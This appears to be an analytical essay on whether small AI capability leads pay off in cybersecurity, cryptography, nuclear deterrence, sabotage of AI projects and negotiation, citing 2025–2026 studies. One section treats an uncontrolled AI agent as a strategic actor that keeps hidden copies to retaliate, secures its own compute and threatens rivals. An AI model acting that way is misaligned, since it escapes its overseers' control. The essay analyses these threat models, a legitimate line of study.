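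Attackers' use of these flaws has grown more slowly. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the number of recorded flaws rose by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, but the number known to be newly exploited rose by only 10%. The ratio of exploited to recorded flaws was 1.4%, down from 2.7% in late 2023. Flaws found with the help of AI were exploited at a similar rate, 1.3% (14 of 1,061).

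Other counts show a larger rise. Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence unit, found that recorded flaws rose 105% in a year and that additions to a US government list of exploited flaws rose 37% (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). The monthly rate therefore rose by about two thirds.

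The growth may have slowed because attackers already had enough flaws. An attacker needs only one way into a system, so a second is worth much less than the first. If attackers did have enough, their returns to finding flaws had partly saturated before defenders improved at all. But it's too early to be confident, because attackers often exploit a flaw months or years after its publication. The counts also leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

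Software makers are searching their own products for flaws too. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives partners access to its Mythos model for this purpose. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* says that one release by the security company Palo Alto Networks had over five times the usual number of patches, and that Oracle is finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic has an interest in reporting such successes, but Microsoft's releases show a similar surge. By Talos's count, Microsoft published about 100 vulnerability advisories a month before June, 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Attackers had already exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October ones.

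Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code. It should if flaws are finite and programmers add few new ones. The numbers so far can't confirm this, because a sudden improvement in searching would produce a surge whether the supply of flaws was limited or practically endless. A better test would be whether the same tools find fewer flaws when they search the same program again.

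### The queue for repairs

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) lists 37,966 possible flaws that its models had found in open-source software by 2 November. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the programs' maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, and knew of patches for 629. The dashboard's figures for 22 May, recorded by the security mailing list Openwall (2026), were 1,596 reported and 97 patched. The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled from about 1,500 to 4,500, because maintainers produced only about one patch for every seven new reports.

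The figures in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) are worse. Only 217 entries in Anthropic's detailed ledger were marked as fixed, just 15 more than in September. Garrity's September review, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), had already noted that the ledger and the dashboard didn't match. But KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that neither includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products. Repairs to open-source code clearly lag far behind the search for flaws, but these figures don't show how well large companies are keeping up.

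People are the main bottleneck. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it can't check findings as fast as its models produce them. Maintainers also have to separate serious flaws from trivial ones, and the models' severity ratings are a poor guide. Garrity's review found that, of the findings rated by both maintainers and Claude, Anthropic's family of models, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high in severity, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

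AI can write patches as well as find flaws, but its patches were unreliable in mid-2026. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of the time to fix six serious flaws under various conditions. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, and sometimes changed how the program behaved. Newer models may do better, but until AI can check and repair flaws reliably, improving those skills should help defenders more than further improving its ability to find flaws.

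New code keeps adding flaws. Suppose programmers add 100 a month and each stays open for three months on average, from the day they write it to the day users install a patch. About 300 flaws are then open at any time, even if the defender eventually finds every one. Halving the delay would halve that number. So a defender that already finds every flaw can't gain from searching better, but it can still gain from acting faster.

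Attackers have been getting faster. Garrity's half-year report found that the median time from a flaw's publication to the first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. Google's researchers attributed much of the rise in exploitation to attackers quickly using flaws that were already public. Searching more cleverly doesn't help the defender with these flaws, because they have already been found.

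Budgets are unequal too. A large company can pay people to check thousands of reports, while a volunteer may have an evening a week for this work. Anthropic now offers free scans to open-source projects that ask for them, but VulnCheck complains that this leaves the checking to maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from these scans.

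### Longer keys

Cryptography gives defenders a far bigger advantage. An attacker who has to guess a secret key of $n$ bits faces $2^n$ possibilities, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. The defender's work grows much more slowly. AES, the most widely used cipher, scrambles data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key, so the longer key takes 40% more rounds but multiplies the number of possible keys by about $3\times10^{38}$. If an attacker became a million times faster at guessing, 20 extra bits would cancel the gain.

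Faster guessing is therefore almost useless, however close the rivals are in computing power. Intelligence can still help by finding a mathematical shortcut, and in July 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found one for attacking HAWK. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. It was designed to withstand quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model, working with one researcher who was not a specialist in the field, found a much better attack in about 60 hours, at a computing cost of roughly $100,000.

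Straznickas and Weis (2026), in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, estimate that recovering a key takes $2^{108}$ operations for one version of HAWK, down from $2^{150}$, and $2^{182}$ for a larger version, down from $2^{288}$. The reduction for the first version is a factor of about four trillion. Even so, $2^{108}$ is about $3\times10^{32}$, so a machine performing $10^{18}$ operations a second would need about ten million years to complete the attack.

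Doubling the size of HAWK's keys would have restored its security. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that longer keys would have made the scheme much harder to justify. NIST's official list of candidates, *Round 3 Additional Signatures*, records that the designers withdrew HAWK. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), they withdrew it about 17 hours after the attack was publicly announced, although Anthropic had told them about it in June.

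A four-trillion-fold improvement in attack gave nobody a practical way to forge signatures at the sizes meant for real use, but it was enough to knock HAWK out of the competition. HAWK was competing against both attackers and other signature schemes. Its advantage over attackers was so large that it could lose most of it and still be safe. But the other schemes offer similar protection, so small differences in efficiency mattered, and HAWK would have lost its lead by doubling its key size.

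People were also close to finding the attack. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close and that a person reached similar results later the same week. If someone would soon have found the attack anyway, the AI's contribution was worth less than the size of the improvement suggests.

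The defender's advantage in cryptography is less certain than these numbers suggest, because nobody has proved that the underlying problems are hard. Cryptography Engineering expects ciphers like AES to hold up well, since their designers deliberately made them messy and hard to untangle. Signatures and other public-key methods depend on a few structured problems, and too few people have studied them to rule out better attacks. SIKE, an earlier public-key candidate, could be broken in an hour on a laptop. One discovery can therefore reduce the defender's multiplier from an astronomical number to almost nothing. A slope for a 1% improvement doesn't capture this, because the returns to intelligence come from a small chance of a very large change.

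### Wearing the advantage down

Attackers can also adapt to whatever defences they meet. In a model of this, Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, gives the chance of a successful breach as

$$q = \frac{q_0\,h(x)}{q_0\,h(x) + (1-q_0)\,[1+\delta(x)\,s\,y]}$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the attacker's and defender's investments in AI, and $q_0$ is the chance of a breach if neither invests. The attacker's investment makes attacks more powerful, which raises $h$, and makes each unit of defence less effective, which lowers $\delta$. Bono calls the second effect the adversarial discount. The term $s$ measures how much information the defender has.

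Bono then divides the effect of one more unit of attack by the effect of one more unit of defence:

$$R = \frac{h'(x)\,[1+\delta(x)\,s\,y]}{h(x)\,\delta(x)\,s} + \frac{|\delta'(x)|\,y}{\delta(x)}$$

If $R$ is below 1, the defender's next unit of investment has more effect than the attacker's. Suppose $\delta s$ starts at 2, and the attacker's first units add to $h$ at a rate of 1 and reduce $\delta$ at a rate of 50% per unit. Before the attacker has invested anything, $R = 0.5 + 1.5y$. At first, the defender's investment is twice as effective as the attacker's, but the two are equally effective once the defender has invested a third of a unit. Once the defender has invested a full unit, the attacker's next unit is twice as effective as the defender's.

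Much of this decline comes from the defender's own diminishing returns, not from adaptation. Even if the attacker couldn't weaken the defences at all, $R$ would be $0.5 + y$ and would reach 1 at half a unit. The discount makes the advantage disappear sooner.

$R$ also doesn't show whether a contest is flat, because both effects are proportional to $q(1-q)$, which cancels out in the ratio. If the chance of a breach is one in a million, $R$ might be 2 even though another unit would be worth almost nothing to either side.

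The model's main result concerns defenders with many systems to protect. If a defender divides a fixed capacity for analysing warnings among ten systems, the initial $R$ is ten times as high as for one system. If it can use what it learns from each system to protect all the others, the initial $R$ doesn't rise. In the example above, the initial $R$ would be 5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. So the defender's advantage may depend less on how clever its AI is than on whether its systems share information.

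### Safer than the neighbours

Bono also considers an attacker that can choose among many organisations. It picks the one with the highest expected value, which is the target's value multiplied by the chance of a breach. A bank worth 300 with a 5% chance of a breach is therefore a better target than a less well defended shop worth 100 with a 10% chance. But among organisations of similar value, the attacker picks those with weaker defences.

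That creates a contest among the defenders. Suppose two firms are each worth 100 to an attacker, each has a 10% chance of a breach if attacked, and the attacker can attack only one of them. The attacker is equally likely to choose either, so each firm expects to lose 5. If one firm cuts its chance of a breach to 9%, the attacker switches to the other. The first firm then expects to lose nothing and the second expects to lose 10. The improvement saves the first firm 5, but would save it only 1 if the attacker were certain to choose it. Even if defence is so strong that further improvements barely reduce the expected loss from an attack, each firm has a strong incentive to be slightly safer than the other.

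Bono describes this as a zero-sum game in which organisations spend too much on protecting themselves and too little on sharing information, though he argues for this rather than deriving it from the model. "Zero-sum" is too strong, at least for the two firms, because their combined expected loss falls from 10 to 9 if both cut their chance of a breach to 9%. The incentive to be safer than the other firm also depends on the attacker having to choose between them. With AI, attacking many organisations at once takes fewer resources, and an attacker with enough resources to try both firms has no reason to spare the safer one.

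## Does deterrence make small leads worthless?

A country that cannot stop an invasion may still be safe if it could destroy the invader's cities afterwards. Defence lowers an attacker's chance of winning, while deterrence prevents an attack by making the attacker's expected losses exceed its gains, even if it would probably win. If the threatened losses are large enough, better odds of victory are worth little or nothing to the attacker, and the victim's safety depends on whether it could still carry out the threat.

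Suppose two rivals each get 50 from peace. Victory is worth 100 and defeat nothing, and retaliation costs the attacker 500, whoever wins. If the attacker wins with probability $p$ and suffers retaliation with probability $r$, attacking is worth $100p - 500r$. That beats peace only if

$$r < \frac{p - \tfrac12}{5}$$

An attacker with an even chance of winning never gains by attacking. An attacker with a 70% chance, a lead of about 147 Elo points, gains only if the chance of retaliation, $r$, is below 0.04, and one that is certain to win gains only if $r$ is below 0.10. Cutting the chance of retaliation by one percentage point adds 5 to the value of attacking, while raising the chance of victory by one point adds 1.

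If $r$ is 0.3, an attack is worth −50 even to a system certain to win. The system will therefore keep the peace and get 50, however strong it becomes. Extra fighting strength is worthless to it at every level of strength, including at parity, where strength is most valuable under the Elo formula.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a related formula for how large a prize would justify a first strike. If the strike disarms the rival with probability $\pi$, retaliation costs $D$ and the attempt itself costs $I$, the prize must be worth at least

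$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

With $D = 500$ and $I = 0$, the prize must be worth 500 if the strike works half the time, 56 if it works 90% of the time, and 5 if it works 99% of the time.

Deterrence doesn't cover every contest, though. Nobody would believe a threat to destroy cities over a lost customer, so $r$ is close to zero in such disputes and small leads keep their value.

### Ten submarines

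A country has a secure second strike if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours published in March 2026, the policy researchers Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy describe three ways to take that ability away. An attacker could destroy every weapon at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survives. The attacker would have to succeed almost completely, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

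That requirement makes the returns to better searching very uneven. Suppose the defender has ten submarines, any one of which could inflict the full damage of 500. The attacker is otherwise certain to win, and it finds and sinks each submarine independently with the same probability.

| Chance of sinking each submarine | Chance that at least one survives | Value of attacking | Attacker's best result |
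|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | −400 | 50 (peace) |
| 90% | 65% | −226 | 50 (peace) |
| 95% | 40% | −101 | 50 (peace) |
| 99% | 9.6% | 52 | 52 (attack) |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 95 | 95 (attack) |

Improving from 50% to 95% gains the attacker nothing, because attacking only becomes worthwhile at about 98.9%. Almost all of the benefit comes from the last percentage point, so returns stay flat over a long range and then rise sharply past a threshold.

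The defender's returns have the same threshold. Against an attacker that sinks each submarine 99% of the time, an eleventh submarine would raise the chance of retaliation to 10.5%, making peace the attacker's better choice again and saving the defender from certain defeat. A twelfth would add almost nothing unless the attacker improved further.

So deterrence makes cognition less valuable for winning battles and more valuable for protecting one's own means of retaliation and finding or disabling the rival's. Rivalry can keep both valuable near the threshold, because each side's progress makes further improvement worthwhile for the other, but neither side gains much by improving when far from the threshold.

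The sharpness of the threshold depends on how damage adds up. Winter-Levy says that most academic theorists consider a 90% success rate nearly useless, because the remaining weapons would still be devastating. US policy has long followed another view, known as damage limitation, which holds that losing twenty cities is much worse than losing two. In the example, suppose each surviving submarine lowers the attacker's payoff by 50, instead of the payoff falling by 500 if any survive. Attacking is then worthwhile once the chance of sinking each submarine exceeds 90%, and its value rises steadily from there. The flat stretch below that point is shorter than before but still covers most of the range.

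The submarines' chances of being found may also not be independent. A new kind of sensor might reveal all ten or none, and then adding more submarines wouldn't help. That is a good reason to keep different kinds of weapon, as the United States does with submarines, bombers and missiles in silos.

### Could AI find them all?

AI could combine faint signals from sonar, satellites and magnetic detectors to track submarines. It could also search satellite images for the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles. But according to 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Lalwani think hiding is easier than finding. A defender can play recordings of submarines underwater, build dummy launchers, hang netting over roads or drive its missile trucks faster. None of this requires the most advanced AI, so a defender can fall some way behind in AI capability and still keep its deterrent.

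An attacker also can't rehearse against a real adversary. It would need about 29 trials in a row without retaliation to be 95% confident that the chance of retaliation is below 10%. A leader might therefore refuse to act on a system's claim to have found every weapon, even if the claim were true.

Other assessments from 2025 support the same conclusion. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most tasks, would not make a disarming strike reliable against a well-prepared nuclear power. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Edward Geist's view that AI may help deception more than detection and so act as a "fog of war machine".

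Pimpale (2026) disagrees in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading country could then afford radar satellites to detect submarines' wakes, underwater drones to follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of space-based interceptors.

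In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million. If the interceptor's price fell to $100,000, stopping missiles would become cheaper than building them. That would be a hundredfold fall, however, and the tenfold fall Pimpale forecasts would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. The illustration also depends on the other country's costs staying the same. If both countries had similar AI and both prices fell tenfold, an interceptor would still cost ten times as much as a missile.

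The danger Pimpale describes therefore comes from a large lead. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* likewise argues that nuclear weapons give countries without a comparable AI base only temporary protection. The two camps disagree about what a large lead would do, but neither gives a reason to expect a small lead to disarm a rival.

A lead of a few months could still matter if military capability changed greatly in that time. Winter-Levy's test is whether AI advances faster than rivals can adapt. Rivals can see new satellites and interceptors, so they have time to respond. They may not see better software for analysing data that a country already collects, so a defender might not know that it needed another submarine. The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines unusually well for parts of the 1960s to 1980s, though never well enough for a disarming strike.

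Mistaken beliefs can have similar effects. Karl Mueller, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, points out that fear of a coming breakthrough could lead a state to attack first even if the breakthrough is impossible. Fear may also lead commanders to move launchers faster or let junior officers order a launch, which protects the ability to retaliate but makes accidents more likely.

### Sabotaging a bid for dominance

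Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a form of deterrence aimed at AI projects themselves. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They expect a state to see a rival's attempt to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) as a threat to its survival. The rival might use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it. The mechanism works as follows:

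1. Each state monitors its rivals' leading AI projects, at first through espionage and later perhaps through inspections.
2. It makes clear which activities it would not tolerate. The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which large numbers of AI systems develop their successors without human involvement.
3. If a rival goes ahead anyway, the state starts with covert sabotage. If that fails it moves on to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres, and eventually to wider hostilities.
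4. A rival that expects this gives up its bid or negotiates, because it doubts that the project would survive to completion.

Deterrence by sabotage differs from nuclear deterrence because the saboteur acts before the dangerous system exists. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains why waiting might not work. If the winner of the race completely dominates the loser, the loser cannot threaten a second strike.

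The threat also has a different kind of cost. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) distinguishes denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from punishment, which makes it costly even if it succeeds. Suppose dominance is worth 100, the present balance is worth 50, and a sabotaged project wastes 10. If sabotage succeeds with probability $s$, the project is worth

$$100(1-s) + 40s = 100 - 60s$$

This is more than 50 unless $s$ is above 0.83. If sabotage instead led to a war that left the developer at −400, a 10% chance of war would be enough to deter the developer. Sabotage alone therefore has to be very reliable to deter. The threat of war can deter even if it is fairly unreliable, but it is far more dangerous to make.

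MIRI, an AI safety research institute, doubts that sabotage could be so reliable. Developers can restore an earlier copy of a model, and even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. According to *Against racing to AGI*, sabotage would probably slow AI progress but not stop it permanently. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, add that a state loses about as much by giving up its programme as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well pursue the programme.

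Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state that carries on with its project. That state would have to spend money on protecting the project and might choose less alarming methods. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to slow a rival, but it means conceding that a determined rival might not be deterred.

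Critics also question where the threshold for an attack would be. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI progress comes in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can work without an exact threshold. The United States hasn't said precisely which cyberattacks on its infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. But a gradual increase in the share of AI research that AI does is much harder to see from outside than a power grid failure.

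That makes detection the more serious problem. Developers might hide a project underground or spread it over many sites, and rivals can't tell what a data centre's models can do just by seeing the building. MIRI considers the plan circular, since states are supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage but would need inspections to know when to make the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja think detection is feasible because today's data centres are large and hot and most laboratories have poor security. They also say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to act. If it took days or weeks, as the critic David Abecassis thinks possible, a state might discover the project too late.

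Attribution matters less for deterrence by denial than for deterrence by punishment. Wildeford and Delaney warn that AI could imitate another country's methods, leaving the victim unsure who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. Their reply holds for the first steps, which are covert. But a victim that blames the wrong country might start a war with it, and the later steps work only if the developer knows whose demands to meet.

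The threat of escalation could also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 US policy review that left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might rather risk American dominance than a nuclear response. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers anyway, and that agreed steps and inspections would reduce them. Rivals would have to agree on the steps before a crisis. Protecting AI projects could make the scheme more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if the projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only missile strikes would be left as a threat.

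In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend nearly the opposite of MAIM, under which states would leave their own projects exposed. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering a rival's new weapons. Under their strategy, extra intelligence would be useful for surviving a rival's lead.

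MAIM would also change the returns to getting ahead. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, someone writing as one of MAIM's authors says that the gap between countries provokes sabotage, and that a gap that reliably stayed small would give less reason for it. A developer would then gain by keeping up but could lose by pulling far ahead. The commenter adds, however, that during an intelligence recursion even a short lead in time could become a large lead in capability.

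### Would AI systems fear retaliation?

The nuclear literature, the sabotage proposal and its critics all base their arguments on states, which have territory, populations and leaders who usually want to survive. An AI system with its own goals might have none of these. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) instead treats the AI itself as the party to deter. It argues that threats may not work on an uncontrolled system that can copy itself and secure its own computers and energy.

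Whether such a system would fear retaliation depends on what it has to lose. Suppose an agent cares only about how many paperclips it makes, and it makes 50 in peace, 100 if it wins, and none in the worst case. Retaliation can't reduce its payoff by 500, because it can't make fewer than zero paperclips. If retaliation destroys everything, attacking yields an expected $100p(1-r)$ paperclips. An agent with a 70% chance of winning would attack if $r$ were below 0.29, compared with 0.04 in the original example, and one certain to win would attack if $r$ were below 0.5.

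For this agent, the chance of victory matters about as much as the chance of retaliation, so small leads regain much of their value. States are easier to deter because they could lose far more in a nuclear war than most disputes are worth. An AI system that already had much besides the disputed prize would also be easier to deter.

An AI agent would also need a credible threat to deter a rival. It might be able to damage the rival's computers, publish its secrets or expose its misconduct to the people who run it. Hidden copies of the agent could preserve that ability after an attack, much as submarines do for states. If any one of a hundred independently hidden copies could retaliate in full, even an attacker certain to win would need about a 99.9% chance of finding each copy for an attack to be worthwhile. But copies also make an agent harder to deter, since it can lose most of them and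 still pursue its goal. A rival would have to threaten something the agent couldn't easily replace, such as its energy supply.

An agent must also be willing to carry out its threat when doing so no longer helps it. Software might have an advantage here if rivals could verify that it would respond automatically. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026) mentions survey experiments suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because people have less control over the response.

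Payne tested how AI models handle such threats by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from signals to strikes. GPT-5.2 had the larger nuclear arsenal in its open-ended games against the other models, but it lost them all because its opponents correctly expected it not to use that arsenal. In games with a deadline, it became much more willing to use nuclear weapons and won 75% of the time.

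These results are weak evidence about how AI systems would defend their own interests. The models were playing human leaders and lost nothing when a simulated country was destroyed. Every game also had a winner, so the scoring gave no value to peace, even though peace is what makes deterrence worthwhile in the original example. Even so, two copies of GPT-5.2 playing each other in a crisis over an alliance went 40 turns without escalating beyond nuclear signalling.

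## If rivals cooperate, does being smarter still pay?

Fighting uses up resources, so rivals can usually divide a prize in a way that leaves both better off than fighting for it. But the stronger side can hold out for a bigger share, so a gain in strength may be worth as much in a peaceful settlement as in a fight.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the standard model. Let the prize be worth 1. The first side would win a fight with probability $p$, and fighting would cost the two sides $c_1$ and $c_2$. The first side then expects $p-c_1$ from a fight and the second expects $1-p-c_2$. These are their fallback outcomes, meaning what each side gets if bargaining fails. Both prefer a settlement to a fight if the first side's share $x$ satisfies

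$$p-c_1 < x < p+c_2$$

In Fearon's example, two people have $100 to divide. Either can start a fight, which would cost each of them $20 and which each has a 50% chance of winning. A fight is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives the first person between $30 and $70 to fighting.

The model doesn't determine where in that range they settle. If they share the saved costs equally, the first side gets the midpoint,

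$$x = p+\frac{c_2-c_1}{2}$$

and each extra percentage point on its chance of winning is worth a percentage point of the prize. If the first person's chance rises to 60%, the range becomes $40 to $80 and the midpoint rises from $50 to $60. So the returns to strength near parity are the same for rivals who never fight as for rivals who do. Making a fight cheaper for oneself also helps, though only half as much. Cutting the first person's cost from $20 to $10 raises the midpoint by $5.

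This works only for strength that the rival believes in. Fearon argues that rivals have private information about their own strength and a motive to exaggerate it, so neither can take the other's word. In his example, if both were certain of winning, each would demand at least $80 and no split would satisfy them. Milder optimism still leaves acceptable splits until both put their chances of winning above 70%. But an improvement that would win a fight may not get the agent a better settlement if the agent can't demonstrate it safely. For example, an AI system that has found a flaw in its rival's software can hardly prove this without helping the rival to fix it.

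### Arming for a settlement

Rivals who expect to settle may still build up their strength to get better terms. Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining versus Fighting*, models two sides that choose how much to spend on arms and then divide the prize peacefully. A weight $w$ sets how far the division follows the odds of winning:

$$x = w\,\frac{C_1}{C_1+C_2} + \frac{1-w}{2}$$

For a prize of $V$, each side spends $wV/4$. Suppose the prize is 100 and a fight would destroy 40% of it:

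| What happens | Each side spends | Each side nets |
|---|---|---|
| They fight | 15 | 15 |
| They settle, dividing by the odds ($w=1$) | 25 | 25 |
| They settle, sharing equally what they save by not fighting ($w=0.6$) | 15 | 35 |
| They always split equally ($w=0$) | 0 | 50 |

Rivals who split a prize according to their odds of winning a fight arm more heavily than rivals who fight over it, because the prize is larger when fighting doesn't destroy part of it. They are still better off than if they had fought.

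With $w=0.6$, raising a side's chance of winning by 10 percentage points is worth only 6% of the prize, compared with 10% in Fearon's model. This is because fighting in Fearon's model imposes the same loss on a side whether it wins or not, but here it damages the prize itself, leaving less for extra strength to win.

*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) compares three rules for dividing disputed land. Under the rule most sensitive to threats, the sides split equally what they gain by not fighting. Under the least sensitive rule, each side falls short of the best settlement it could hope for by the same amount. Two similar sides arm less under the least sensitive rule and both end up better off, but very dissimilar sides may not agree on which rule is better. Trade can strengthen the effect. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*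 finds that some rules can support peace without arms when the gains from trade are large, while the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in economics, always leads to some arming.

A convention of splitting equally therefore removes the return to strength for as long as each side expects the other to follow it. *Governance and Norms as Determinants of Arming* (Garfinkel, McBride and Skaperdas, 2012) treats such norms as one of two limits on arming, along with governance, such as courts that enforce property rights.

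An existing division can have a similar effect without a norm of fairness. Suppose Fearon's two people already hold $50 each, and the split changes only if one of them would rather fight than keep it. If fighting costs $20, the first person would need more than a 70% chance of winning to prefer it, so a smaller lead gains them nothing. Added strength changes the odds of winning most when the two are evenly matched, but a small gain from that point doesn't change the split.

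The link also fails when the fallback doesn't depend on strength. If a buyer and a seller can't agree on the price of a bicycle, the buyer keeps the money and the seller keeps the bicycle. The buyer's ability to beat the seller at chess or in a fight won't lower the price. Intelligence can still help the buyer judge how low the seller would go, but that is a different skill and needs separate evidence.

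### Two prices for a broken bicycle

In December 2025 Anthropic let its Claude models trade the belongings of 69 employees. *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and gives each person's agent a budget of $100. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals with no human involvement. In the market whose trades the employees actually carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

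Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. Claude Opus 4.5, then its frontier model, represented everyone in two of them. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. For the same item, Opus sellers earned $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12, so either advantage was worth at least a fifth of a typical sale. In one case, the same buyer and seller agreed on $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

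These estimates suggest that replacing two Haiku agents with two Opus agents would raise the price by only 23 cents, because an Opus seller adds $2.68 and an Opus buyer takes off $2.45. The buyer and seller each have a reason to want the better model, but if both use it, their gains almost cancel, much as they did for the two laboratories that adopted the same algorithm.

Opus sellers averaged $24.18 when they sold to Haiku buyers and $18.63 when they sold to Opus buyers. Some of that $5.55 gap may reflect different goods, since it is more than twice the $2.45 estimate, which compares prices for the same item. Even the smaller estimate could be too high, because Anthropic assigned the models at random but not the deals, and Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities. Opus agents did complete about two more deals per person than Haiku agents.

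The two models differed greatly in capability. The experiment shows that a large lead was worth a couple of dollars, but not whether a small lead between closely matched models would be worth more or less per unit of capability.

Employees hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. This matters for the argument about rivalry because people who don't know they are losing have little reason to pay for a better agent.

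Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, come closer to measuring a trend. They had six Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, bargain with each other over products such as cars and electronics. The larger models got bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller ones as sellers. In a wider comparison, the choice of seller mattered more than the choice of buyer. The average discount varied by up to 14.9 percentage points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller.

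Some of the weaker agents' losses came from plain mistakes, such as buying over budget or selling below cost. Once a model stops making these mistakes, any further gain has to come from outwitting the other side.

### Bigger deals or bigger shares?

In some negotiations, a smarter agent can increase the two sides' joint profit. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller and a buyer had to agree on both a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. Pairs of the weakest models achieved 91.0% of the greatest possible joint profit, while pairs of flagship models achieved 98.9%. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, which the flagships never did.

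These returns have nearly run out, since a perfect pair would gain only another 1.1 percentage points. The flagships also took longer to agree, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75. When Liang and Xu penalized delay, the advantage disappeared. The flagships earned 65.3% of the possible profit and the weakest models earned 65.4%.

A model's provider was a better guide than its capability to which side got the larger share of the profit. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Alibaba's flagship was the weakest seller against other providers' models and kept 27% of the profit. Greater capability helped among OpenAI's models. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% and the smaller GPT-5-mini got 35.2%.

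The level of patience set in each agent's prompt had the largest effect on the division, explaining 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment was designed to produce. Anyone can change that setting without a better model. A more intelligent agent could choose its own settings better, but a person who knew the right setting would get much of the benefit with an ordinary agent.

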